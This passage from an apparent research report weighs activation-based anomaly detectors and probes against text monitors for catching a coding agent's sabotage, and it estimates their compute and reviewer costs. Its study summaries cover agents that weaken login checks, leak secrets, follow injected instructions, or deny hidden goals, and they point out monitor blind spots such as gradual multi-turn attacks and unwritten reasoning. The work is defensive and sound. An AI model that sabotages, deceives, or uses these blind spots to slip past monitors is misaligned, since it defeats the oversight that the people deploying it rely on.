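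Finally, the company should test simpler scores with the same number of reserved reviews. These could include how unusual the action's text is or how uncertain the agent was about each token. If one of them finds as many of the actions that the output monitor missed, the company can get the same protection without a detector that works on activations. Staged sabotage is still an imperfect substitute for real sabotage, because an agent instructed to cause harm may process the task differently from one that chooses to.

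## Evidence on what activations add to text

An anomaly score earns its share of the reviews only if activations reveal something about harmful actions that the output monitor misses in the text. Denamganaï sets out where this is possible. Many different runs of a model, with different reasons behind them, could produce the same transcript. The transcript settles a claim about the run only if the claim is true of every one of them. For a monitor that observes x, the claims it can settle are

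A(x) = ⋂ {claims true of run π : π would produce x}

where ⋂ means that a claim has to hold for all those runs. A monitor that reads the activations as well as the transcript can rule out more runs, so it can settle more claims. It can beat an ideal reader of the transcript only on those extra claims. A monitor that reads the activations alone may even do worse, because activations need not preserve every detail of the text.

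If the agent's four lines send passwords to an outside address, a reader who understands the code can see that in the transcript, and activations add nothing. But if the lines repair the test and also weaken the login check, the transcript may not show whether the agent knew it was weakening the check, because an honest mistake could have produced the same lines.

The company can also use inconclusive evidence. Suppose 1,000 actions look equally innocent in the text and ten are harmful, so each has a 1% chance of being harmful. If some pattern of activations accompanies eight of the harmful actions and 80 of the harmless ones, an action with the pattern has about a 9% chance of being harmful, and the reviewer should read the actions with that pattern first. Activations therefore help an ideal reader only if they change the probability of harm given the transcript.

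A model's weights and the exact text it processed determine its activations, apart from small numerical differences, so anyone with both can recompute the activations by running the model again. Activations are therefore useful because they record how this particular agent responds to the text, which an outside reader cannot work out from the text alone, and because they can reflect text that the output monitor never sees, such as private reasoning or a system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation).

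### Tests that the transcript could answer

Denamganaï uses this limit to explain several disappointing results for monitors of internals. He describes *Benchmarking deception probes via black-to-white performance boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025), which compares a monitor that sees a probe's scores with the same monitor without them. The difference measures what the probe adds rather than how well the probe works alone, which is close to what the software company needs to know. The gain was weak, and the scores made the monitor worse on the one dataset where the public text settled whether a statement was true. McKenzie and colleagues had success averaging the two kinds of score, which suggests that the result depends on the task and on how a company combines the monitors.

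Other work in Denamganaï's survey supports the same conclusion. Some tools describe activations in English, but a model could pass the usual tests for these tools by reading only the transcript. In a comparison on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, tools that used only the models' inputs and outputs did better than tools that used the models' internals.

His own experiment has the same limitation. It used a tool that describes an activation in English and a second network that rebuilds the activation from the description. In all 320 comparisons, the correct description produced a closer reconstruction than descriptions of other conversations. But when the alternative differed from the correct description by a single false claim, such as "copyright" instead of "trademark", the correct one produced the closer reconstruction only 60% of the time (95% confidence interval: 47% to 73%).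 The tool captured what a conversation was about but was poor at distinguishing true from false details. All the false claims concerned the conversation's content, so a reader of the transcript could have checked them, and the experiment could not have revealed an advantage for activations even if one exists.

Activations can add information when the transcript does not settle a question, but monitors do not always manage to use it. Another study that Denamganaï cites tested lie detectors on seven kinds of lie, and every detector did worst on lies that the transcript alone could not expose. However, tools called activation oracles have recovered secrets that researchers had fine-tuned into a model and that appeared nowhere in its conversations.

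### Running the same text again

If activations do help, it might be because they contain traces of the decision itself. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the original computation matters, using two tasks. In the first, a model reads a post by someone who asks whether they were in the wrong, and the user adds a hint about the answer. In the second, an agent decides whether to accept a code change it has retrieved, but the retrieved data contains an injected instruction to accept.

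Each model also did the task without the hint or instruction. The monitor had to predict whether removing the hint or instruction would change the model's answer. The researchers kept only runs in which the model gave the answer that the hint or instruction called for, so the monitor couldn't tell from the answer alone. They also switched off the models' written reasoning.

One monitor is a small set of additional weights that is switched on only after the model has answered. It reads the activations stored during the exchange and answers a yes-or-no question about them. To check that it could use hidden information, researchers added a random pattern to the model's activations, either unchanged or with its sign reversed. The monitor learned to report which version they had added, although nothing in the text indicated it.

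Oldfield and colleagues then trained separate monitors on four versions of each exchange. The first kept the original computation. The second ran a paraphrase of the input through the model. The third kept the wording but put the whole exchange in one user message. The fourth kept both the wording and the turns but added a system prompt saying that this was a replay. Each monitor had to predict what the model had done in the original run. The table gives their mean AUROCs and two simpler measures.

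| Monitor | Hint: Qwen3 14B | Hint: Qwen3 32B | Hint: Gemma 4 12B | Hint: Gemma 4 31B | Code: Qwen3 14B | Code: Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original computation | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Single message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
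| Answer margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Untrained model's own answer | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

The code task has only two models because the larger ones accepted or rejected almost everything. Across both tasks, the monitor scored 0.004 to 0.014 higher with the original computation than with the strongest of the three altered versions, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in five of the six cases. Most of the information the monitor used was therefore still present when the model processed the same words in another format. Paraphrasing lowered the score more, by 0.02 to 0.10.

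Small differences in AUROC can still matter at low false-alarm rates. Under the equal-variance formula used earlier, an increase from 0.96 to 0.974 raises the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate from 56% to 66%. Oldfield and colleagues did not measure detection at that false-alarm rate, but they reported F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. The original computation raised F1 by up to 0.04 on the hint task and made no notable difference on the code task.

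The answer margin is the gap between the log probabilities that the model gave to its two possible answers in the original run. A small gap suggests that the hint determined the answer. The margin worked almost as well as the trained monitors on the hint task. On the code task, it was near chance for one model and had the highest AUROC for the other, although the confidence interval for its lead over the original-computation monitor includes zero. A company could compute this margin for a yes-or-no decision, but a four-line code change has no single alternative to compare it with.

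The original computation was more useful on unstable cases, where paraphrasing the post changed whether the hint had altered the answer. These cases made up 13% to 17% of the test examples in the hint task. All the monitors did worse on them, but the one with the original computation remained the best on average for every model, often by a wider margin than before. The answer margin's AUROC was as much as 0.275 lower on these examples than on the rest. This makes sense because running a paraphrase gives misleading evidence when the model reacts to it differently. Sabotage that depends on small details of a situation might be similar, but nobody has tested that here.

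Access to the original computation also helped the monitor on Qwen3 14B predict the effect of a hint that the model had not yet seen. The benefit therefore does not come only from detecting that the model is following the hint.

These results do not show that text is nearly as good as activations, because every altered version still ran through the same model and every trained monitor read that model's activations. A weaker output monitor judges the transcript with a different network, which may respond differently to hints or injected instructions. Oldfield and colleagues compared several ways of obtaining activations from one model but did not test a monitor that used a different model to read the transcript.

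If the company has kept exact transcripts, it can run them through the agent again to score old actions offline. Oldfield and colleagues did this, and their monitors performed almost identically on recomputed and live activations.

### Text monitors with the same training

Raghav (2026) compared a probe with outside text monitors in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*. An agent holds a secret, such as a software deployment token, that its operator has told it never to share. A second agent asks for the secret over up to 20 rounds, and the first agent often refuses for a while before giving in. The probe reads the first agent's activations at the last token of the input, so the score is ready before the agent writes anything.

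Raghav scored the same moments with two monitors that read text: a commercial model that received no training examples, and a simple classifier trained on the same labelled cases as the probe to learn which words tended to come before a leak. He compared each leaking response only with other responses from the same scenario and round, so that a monitor could not do well just by rating early rounds as risky.

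On test episodes with Qwen3-32B, the AUROC was 0.98 for the probe, 0.75 for the untrained monitor and 0.96 for the word classifier. With its threshold set so that about 5% of ordinary responses exceeded it, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaks. The untrained monitor caught ten while flagging a similar share of responses in episodes without a leak. The word classifier, which also had labels, nearly matched the probe's AUROC, so comparing the probe only with the untrained monitor would overstate what activations add. On scenarios absent from the training data, the probe's AUROC was higher than the word classifier's by 0.035 on Qwen3-32B and 0.043 on a second model, gpt-oss-20b.

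The probe also did not reliably distinguish permitted disclosures from forbidden ones. When Raghav changed the operator's rule to allow sharing and replayed leaking responses, the typical score did not change. In new episodes, at least 97% of disclosures made just after the agent had read the secret scored above the threshold, whether or not the rule forbade them. At other times, 61% of forbidden disclosures scored above it, compared with 33% of permitted ones. At the software company, such a probe might flag the agent whenever it used a credential it was supposed to use.

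Combining the probe with a text check did not help either. Raghav set a strict threshold that flagged about one in 20 of the episodes without a leak. At that threshold, the probe alone caught ten of the 38 leaking episodes, while the best rule that required both monitors to agree caught nine. The test was small, with six similar scenarios, and a filter that searched the finished message for the secret would have caught every leak. But it shows how easily researchers can mistake a gain from training for a gain from activations.

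In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that activations can beat text at detecting harmful agent behaviour. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, labelled by whether the model's reply contradicted something established earlier in the conversation. They then applied the probes to agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task while doing ordinary work. After each step, they appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probes' scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

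On two collections of agent tasks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitors. The gap was much wider at a false-alarm rate of 1%. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, one probe's detection rate on steps after the side task began was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of a text monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open model.

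The probe must have caught at least a quarter of these steps without the text monitor, however much the two monitors' flags overlapped. That is more than the 17% of missed actions that an anomaly score had to catch to break even in the earlier example, although the false-alarm rate there was 0.5%. Hollinsworth and colleagues also cite Parrack's benchmark among results in which probes did at least as well as text monitors. This is consistent with the weak gain that Denamganaï reports, because a probe that matches a text monitor can still add little if it catches the same cases.

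The comparison probably favours the probes in two ways. First, the agent had been instructed to pursue the side task, and its activations could reflect that instruction, while the text monitors saw neither the agent's system prompt nor its reasoning. The instruction cannot explain the whole result, since the researchers counted the steps before the agent began the side task as harmless. But an agent that misbehaved for its own reasons would have no such instruction for its activations to reflect. Second, the text monitors were general-purpose language models rather than classifiers trained on the same transcripts, and Raghav's results suggest that such training could make a large difference. Some of the strongest commercial models did badly because they blocked many of the requests.

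Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that cannot be detected from the transcript, using models fine-tuned to pursue hidden goals and deny them. Two of these models gave the same denial of the same goal, although one was lying and the other was telling the truth. A reader who saw only the text would have to guess, but a probe distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.995. This is direct evidence that a probe can outperform a text-only reader in a case where Denamganaï's limit allows it.

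Across eight such models, the probe's AUROC was at least 0.904 on five, 0.81 and 0.83 on two, and 0.63 on the last. A simpler measure did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probe. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully, then compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This requires the model's output probabilities but no trained probe.

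The probe detected a hidden goal only when the model was in a situation that triggered the goal. One model steered customers towards a particular cloud provider if its system prompt described them as enterprise users. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials of this goal to enterprise users, at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but flagged only 2% of its denials to free-tier users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model might not "believe" it has the goal when talking to free-tier users. This is a problem for inspecting a model before deployment, but less so for runtime monitoring, because a runtime monitor reads the agent's activations while the agent acts on the goal.

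### When reasoning is not written out

Output monitoring is easier when a capable agent writes down its reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues consider written reasoning an unreliable source of evidence in the future. They cite several cases in which developers accidentally put pressure on it during training, and work showing that models can do more and more without it. If developers stopped producing models with readable reasoning, a monitor could determine less from the transcript.

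Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) examined this possibility in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. In latent reasoning, the model instead passes a short series of internal states from one step to the next without turning them into words. The researchers trained versions of one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, to reason in writing, reason latently or answer immediately.

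The researchers gave the models math problems and general-knowledge questions, sometimes with a hint containing the correct answer. As in Oldfield's study, the monitor had to detect whether the hint had changed the model's answer. They fine-tuned the models further so that all of them would rely on hints often enough to study.

The study's monitors included probes that read the activations for the answer, and language models fine-tuned to detect reliance on hints. The study also used the logit lens, which translates internal states into the words they most resemble, to give the text monitor a rough version of the latent reasoning. The table compares written reasoning with CODI, one of the study's two kinds of latent reasoning. "Familiar" data is like the monitors' training data, and "new" data comes from a different dataset for the same kind of task. The familiar figures are calculated from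 the reported averages on new data and the reported changes between familiar and new data.

| Reasoning and monitor | Maths, familiar | Maths, new | Questions, familiar | Questions, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written, text monitor | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written, probe | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Latent, text monitor with answer only | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Latent, text monitor with translated states | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
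| Latent, probe | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |

The results on mathematics support monitoring internals. The text monitor's AUROC was 0.92 with written reasoning but 0.81 when the reasoning was latent and only the answer was available. The probe's AUROC was about 0.90 in both cases. Translating the latent states recovered most of the text monitor's lost performance, although some of this gain disappeared on new problems.

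The written reasoning helped on mathematics because models that copied a hinted answer often wrote calculations that contradicted it. When a hint had changed the answer, the answer disagreed with the last calculated step 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise.

The general-knowledge questions had no such giveaway. A model can write a plausible argument for almost any answer, and the reasoning failed to mention the hint in only 26% of the cases where a hint had changed the answer. The text monitor's AUROC was just 0.68 with this reasoning. It rose to 0.82 when Ferreira and colleagues replaced the reasoning in those cases with reasoning from random other questions to create more mismatches. Much of a coding agent's work is probably closer to these questions than to arithmetic. An agent can give a reasonable explanation for a harmful change, and a monitor cannot refute it by checking one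 calculation.

Losing readable reasoning would therefore hurt output monitors most where the reasoning currently exposes a contradiction. An anomaly score could then be less accurate and still improve on the output monitor. But monitors of internals may not remain reliable either. On new general-knowledge questions, the AUROC of the probe for CODI fell from 0.91 to 0.74, and that of the probe for the second kind of latent reasoning fell from 0.78 to 0.53, almost to chance. Ferreira and colleagues also warn that training against a monitor can make either written reasoning or internal states harder to monitor. The tests involve a single model with only a billion parameters, so they offer little basis for predicting how well such probes would work on a frontier agent.

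A text monitor that can read an agent's reasoning may still be unable to use it. In Raghav's experiments on gpt-oss-20b, two untrained text monitors that read the agent's private reasoning just before it acted scored 0.60 and 0.36, while a probe on the activations for that reasoning scored 0.93. The probe's training labels probably account for some of the difference, but an agent may also write out its reasoning without stating what it is about to do.

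### From probes to anomaly detectors

Nearly all this evidence comes from monitors trained on labelled examples. Denamganaï's limit also applies to anomaly detectors, because it depends on what a monitor reads, not on how it is trained. The AUROCs do not transfer to anomaly detectors, however. A successful probe shows that the activations contain a useful signal, but the probe used labels to find it. Mahalanobis distance can miss a difference that a probe finds easily, as the idealised layer showed earlier.

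A probe's failure is better evidence about how an anomaly detector will perform than its success is. If a flexible probe with plenty of suitable labels cannot find a kind of harm in a set of activations, an anomaly detector that uses the same activations will probably not find it either. But if the probe failed because its labels were unsuitable, the detector may still work. Every leak in the training data for Raghav's probe was forbidden, which gave it no basis for distinguishing permitted disclosures. A company could include permitted disclosures in a detector's trusted set, and the detector might then let them pass. It might also let forbidden ones pass if the agent processed both in the same way.

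Anomaly detection needs no examples of the misbehaviour, but Hollinsworth's results make this less of an advantage. The probes detected hidden side tasks after training mostly on artificial conversations about true and false statements, which are much easier to collect than examples of sabotage. If that kind of transfer holds for agents that misbehave without instructions, an anomaly detector would have to catch harm that both the output monitor and a general lie-detecting probe miss to be useful. It could still help when an agent causes harm without saying or implying anything it believes to be false.

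Existing tests of anomaly detectors provide little evidence of what activations add to text. Johnston's detectors could tell the correct rule from the faulty one even when both gave the same answer. But each prompt contained the name that determined which rule the model should follow, so someone who knew which names belonged to which group could have solved the whole task from the text.

The software company could run a fairer comparison using the models and data it already has. It could feed the agent's transcripts to its trusted output monitor, record that monitor's activations, and compute the same anomaly score from them with the same trusted set. If this score detected as much sabotage as the one based on the agent's activations, the agent's activations would add little. The company could also use a control from Oldfield and colleagues, replaying both the trusted examples and the new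 actions through the agent in a different format and then refitting the detector. Equal performance would suggest that the score captures how the agent reacts to the text in general, and that the original computation is not essential.

Hollinsworth's follow-up questions might also reduce the harmless variation that can hide an abnormal reason. The activations behind a one-word answer to "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" should vary less with programming language, library or file length than those behind a code change, so an anomaly might be easier to detect. None of these studies fitted an anomaly detector to such answers, and the company would have to check that honest work on an unfamiliar task does not change these activations as much as misbehavior does.

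## Computing cost and tiered monitoring

The output monitor already costs the software company some computing, a short delay before each action and 1,000 reviews per 100,000 actions. An anomaly score adds costs of its own:

- reading the agent's activations, and storing them if the company wants to search them later
- computing the score
- any further delay before an action takes effect
- gathering a trusted set and renewing it as the agent's work changes
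- refitting the detector and resetting its threshold whenever the company updates the agent
- reviewers' time

The first three depend heavily on the kind of score. The others are similar for every anomaly detector and consist mostly of people's time.

### Reading activations while the agent works

The agent already computes its activations when it generates text, so a monitor that reads them as the agent works adds only its own arithmetic. By McKenzie and colleagues' formulas, Llama 3.3 70B, the model they monitored, performs about 140 billion arithmetic operations per token. Their best kind of probe reads a single layer and adds about 16,000.

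Mahalanobis distance takes more computation than a probe because it multiplies the activations by a whole matrix. For one layer of the same model, with 8,192 activations, this takes about 134 million operations per token, or 0.1% of the model's own computation. Using all 80 layers would add almost 8%, and the matrices would occupy more than 20 gigabytes of memory. An output monitor with eight billion parameters would still need more arithmetic, about 16 billion operations for every token it reads. The company could also make the arithmetic negligible by averaging the activations over each action and computing one distance per layer for that action.

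Counting operations leaves out the time spent moving data. *GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) measured the total slowdown on a nine-billion-parameter model running on one GPU. With 1,000 monitors running at once, each a small logical rule about a few sparse-autoencoder features, the model kept 97–98% of its normal output per second. At eight requests per second, the 99th-percentile time per token rose by 5.5%. With 1,000 ordinary linear probes reading every layer and token instead, the model kept about 96% of its normal output per second.

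Storing activations can slow a model more than the monitor's arithmetic does. Holding the activations of all 42 layers in memory until the end of each step reduced the model's throughput by 7.2%, before any monitor used them. Spanioli and David therefore process each layer's activations as soon as they appear and keep only small summaries.

Some anomaly scores need more computation than this. Counting the features that were never active on a trusted example requires checking the whole dictionary, because any feature could be the new one. When Spanioli and David ran probes that computed all 16,000 features, the model's output speed fell by about 4% with probes on one layer and 20% with probes on all 42. These figures measure only speed. Many of the monitors were synthetic, and the accuracy tests used fixed text-classification tasks instead of agents.

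Storage is cheap if the company is selective about which activations it keeps. For an agent the size of Llama 3.3 70B, with 400 tokens per action and two bytes per activation value, one layer produces about 655 gigabytes per 100,000 actions, and all 80 layers produce about 52 terabytes. McKenzie and colleagues stored 414 gigabytes of datasets and activations for less than $10 a month. The company could also keep only the transcripts and recompute activations when it needs them. Recomputing made almost no difference to Oldfield's monitors.

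### Running the model a thousand times

Functional attribution requires the company to run each action through many slightly altered versions of the model, so it cannot reuse the agent's ordinary computation. Creating these versions also requires gradients, which a model does not compute in normal use.

With 1,000 versions, Keenan and colleagues' method took about 12 seconds per case on Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for detectors that use activations. On Llama 3.1 8B, it took 26 seconds. At these rates, checking 100,000 actions would take 333 hours of GPU time on the smaller model and 722 on the larger one. Checking the company's agent would probably take longer, because the test cases were single replies to single prompts, while an agent's action can follow a long history.

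Using only 250 versions would cut the computation to about a quarter. Keenan and colleagues found that detection on an image classifier was stable with 250 or more, but they did not report the same test on language models.

Scoring each action while the agent waits would also cause delays. The timings are averages over 939 cases that shared the work of creating the versions, so the company would have to keep the versions ready. A copy of an eight-billion-parameter model is about 16 gigabytes, so 1,000 full copies would need 16 terabytes. Even then, at 26 seconds per action, the agent would wait 3.6 hours over an episode of 500 actions. A distance computed from activations is ready almost as soon as the agent finishes writing.

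Only the operator of the model can compute either kind of score. If the company rents its agent through an online service, it receives text and perhaps some output probabilities, but no activations, weights or gradients. It would have to ask the provider to run the detector, and either share its own trusted examples or rely on the provider's.

### Cheap probes as a first filter

One way to save compute is to run a compute-heavy monitor only on cases that a lighter one has flagged. McKenzie and colleagues tested this arrangement, called a cascade, with probes that detect *high-stakes* conversations. In these conversations a model's output could have serious consequences, such as when someone asks for medical or investment advice. They trained the probes on artificial conversations that GPT-4o wrote and labelled, and tested them on six other datasets.

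The probes ranked conversations about as well as language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using roughly a millionth of the computing. By the formulas above, a probe takes about 16,000 operations per token, while the eight-billion-parameter monitor takes 16 billion. This saving depends entirely on already having the activations. If the company had to run the 70-billion-parameter model just to obtain them, the probe would take almost nine times as much computing as the eight-billion-parameter monitor.

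At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe's detection rate was also well below that of the best language-model monitor (43% versus 55%). To get some of the language model's accuracy with less compute, McKenzie and colleagues scored every conversation with the probe and sent those with scores closest to the median to a language model. They averaged the two scores for these conversations and kept the probe's score for the rest.

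In the cascade, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B run on only 40% of the conversations performed as well as one run on all of them. For monitors that outperformed the probe alone, the cascade typically matched their performance with a third to half of the computation. It did not improve on the best result of the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama 3.3 70B, but came close with much less computation.

The software company should send on the actions with the highest scores, rather than those nearest the median as McKenzie and colleagues did. Half of their test conversations were high-stakes, so the median score fell roughly where the two kinds met and the probe was least certain. At the company, one action in 10,000 is harmful, so the actions nearest the median are ordinary honest work. McKenzie and colleagues also tried sending on the highest scores and found it less consistent, but that result has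 little bearing on rare harm because half of their cases were positive.

These probes were also trained on labelled examples, and they detect high stakes rather than misbehaviour. An agent can give honest advice about a dangerous illness or sabotage a change that looks trivial. Still, a company could use such a probe to decide where to run an anomaly score that takes a lot of computation, because an undetected problem does more damage in a payment system than in a page footer. The company would first need to test the probe on its own agent, because the word "emergency" was enough to make the probe rate a harmless question about a food delivery as high-stakes.

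### Probes in Gemini

Google DeepMind has gone further and deployed probes alongside its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research behind these probes, which look for requests to help with cyberattacks. They read only what users send, so they monitor misuse by people and provide no direct evidence about a misbehaving agent. But they had to handle inputs that differ from their training data, as any activation monitor will.

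The difference in length between training and test inputs hurt the probes most. Most of the probes were trained on short inputs, because training on long ones took 22 times as much computation. The long test inputs contained whole code repositories and often ran to hundreds of thousands of tokens. The table compares several classifiers on attack requests and ordinary traffic.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary inputs |
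|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe (learned weighting of tokens) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe that adds up 20 highest token scores | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Probe chosen for further tests | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

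Averaging a probe's scores over a long input hides a short signal, and taking the highest scores raises false alarms, as with anomaly scores for long actions. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for further tests averages scores within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. It did nearly as well on long inputs as the probe trained on them. A company could try the same method on anomaly scores without extra training.

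No classifier was best at everything. The chosen probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. This weakness matters for monitoring agents because their sabotage might also develop gradually. Kramár and colleagues did not test probes that combine activations from every layer, a method they attribute to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026).

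Their cascade accepts inputs below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends only those in between to Gemini for a decision. When it sent 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash, its overall error was lower than that of either the probe or Flash alone. In another comparison, a cascade had a lower error than Flash while using about a fiftieth of the compute. The uncertainties are wide enough that the ranking could change. The error measure weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, which suits a service with many honest users but might not suit a company worried about lasting damage.

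### Two tiers of anomaly scores

Keenan and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for anomaly detection, in which a score computed quickly from activations picks out candidates and functional attribution confirms them. Nobody appears to have published a test of this pair, but the compute it would likely need and the detection performance it would likely lose are easy to work out.

Suppose the software company uses all 1,000 reviews for anomaly detection. The cheap score passes the top 5% of actions to functional attribution, which sends the top 1,000 of those 5,000, or 1% of all actions, to review. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs per action of the two scores and q is the share that the first passes on, the computing cost per action is

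C = c₁ + qc₂

With the times measured on Gemma 2 2B, the average time per action is 0.1 + 0.05 × 12, or 0.7 seconds. For 100,000 actions, the company needs about 19 hours of GPU time instead of 333, a saving of 94%.

The loss depends on the first tier. Let d₁ be the share of harmful actions that the cheap score passes on, and d₂ the share of those that functional attribution then sends to review. The overall detection rate is

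d = d₁d₂

It can never exceed d₁. If the cheap score drops a harmful action, the expensive score never sees it.

Suppose functional attribution has an AUROC of 0.98, both scores follow the equal-variance normal model used earlier, and the scores are independent among harmless actions and among harmful actions. Functional attribution would then catch 72% of harmful actions with 1,000 reviews if it ran on every action. The table shows the results when a score that takes less compute screens the actions first.

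| AUROC of cheap score | Harm passed on, top 5% | Harm sent to review, top 5% | Harm passed on, top 20% | Harm sent to review, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.816 | 36% | 35% | 67% | 60% |
| 0.90 | 57% | 56% | 83% | 75% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 74% | 93% | 83% |

In the first row, the low-compute score has the mean AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on the Mistral test models. The company uses 94% less computing but catches an average of 3.5 of its ten harmful actions instead of 7.2. Passing on 20% of actions recovers much of the loss and takes about 69 hours of GPU time.

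In the last row, the cascade catches slightly more harm than functional attribution alone, even though the first tier misses a quarter of it. The first tier removes 95% of the honest actions, so functional attribution can use a much lower threshold on the rest. This advantage depends on the two scores raising false alarms on different honest actions. If the first tier sent on all the honest actions with the highest functional-attribution scores, the threshold could not be lowered, and the cascade would catch 54% of the harm.

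The problem is worse if the score that takes less compute misses the harm that the other score is meant to catch. In the earlier test with user biographies, functional attribution had an AUROC of 0.982 and Mahalanobis distance had 0.554. Under the same normal model, the top 5% of Mahalanobis distances would include only about 7% of the triggered cases, so a cascade that passed only that 5% to functional attribution would lose nearly all of functional attribution's advantage.

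The company can reduce this risk by choosing some of the 5,000 actions in other ways. It could include actions that scored just below the output monitor's threshold for review, and every action that touches passwords, payments or deployment. It should also compute both scores for all its staged sabotage, which has few enough actions to make this practical, and count how many the first tier would have dropped.

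### The cost that binds

Suppose an hour of GPU time costs $3 and an hour of a reviewer's time costs $60. At five minutes each, 1,000 reviews would cost $5,000. With a model as small as Gemma 2 2B, running functional attribution on every action would cost about $1,000, while using it in the cascade would cost about $60.

A capable agent would be much larger. If the time rose in proportion to size, an agent with 100 times as many parameters would need 20 minutes of GPU time per action, and scoring all 100,000 actions would cost $100,000. The cascade would cut this to about $5,000, as much as the reviews cost. These estimates may be too high, since the time only about doubled between the two models that Keenan and colleagues tested, but longer transcripts would raise them. Functional attribution can therefore be too expensive to run on every action, while a score that reuses activations is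 unlikely to be.

The trusted set could cost far more. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each of 5,000 trusted examples and 1,000 held-back ones, the work would take 500 hours and cost $30,000. Six batches of 100,000 actions require the same amount of reviewing. If the company reserved only 50 reviews per batch for actions flagged by the anomaly score, those reviews would take 120 batches to add up to 500 hours. The company would also have to repeat the work on the trusted set after each model update, although refitting takes little computing. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes in at most two hours on one GPU.

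A smaller set might be enough. With only 50 trusted images, one version of functional attribution reached an AUROC of 0.988 on a ten-class image classifier, and Keenan and colleagues saw little improvement beyond 250 images. Programming work is much more varied, so the company will probably need more.

The company could also skip most of the checking. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, 6,000 unchecked actions contain fewer than one harmful action on average. This 0.01% contamination is far below the 1% that barely affected functional attribution in the image test. The company could collect the set from the new model's first days of work and rely on the output monitor until the detector was ready.

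This shortcut assumes that abnormal reasons are as rare as harmful results. An agent that often aims only to pass the tests would violate this assumption, and the checks might not reveal that, because reviewers see the agent's results but not its reasons.

Reviewing time is therefore the main limit when monitoring with a score that reuses activations. The score takes little computing, and the company can easily gather trusted examples if it accepts the assumption behind them. If it does not, trusted data becomes the limit, and more reviewing time will not necessarily solve that.
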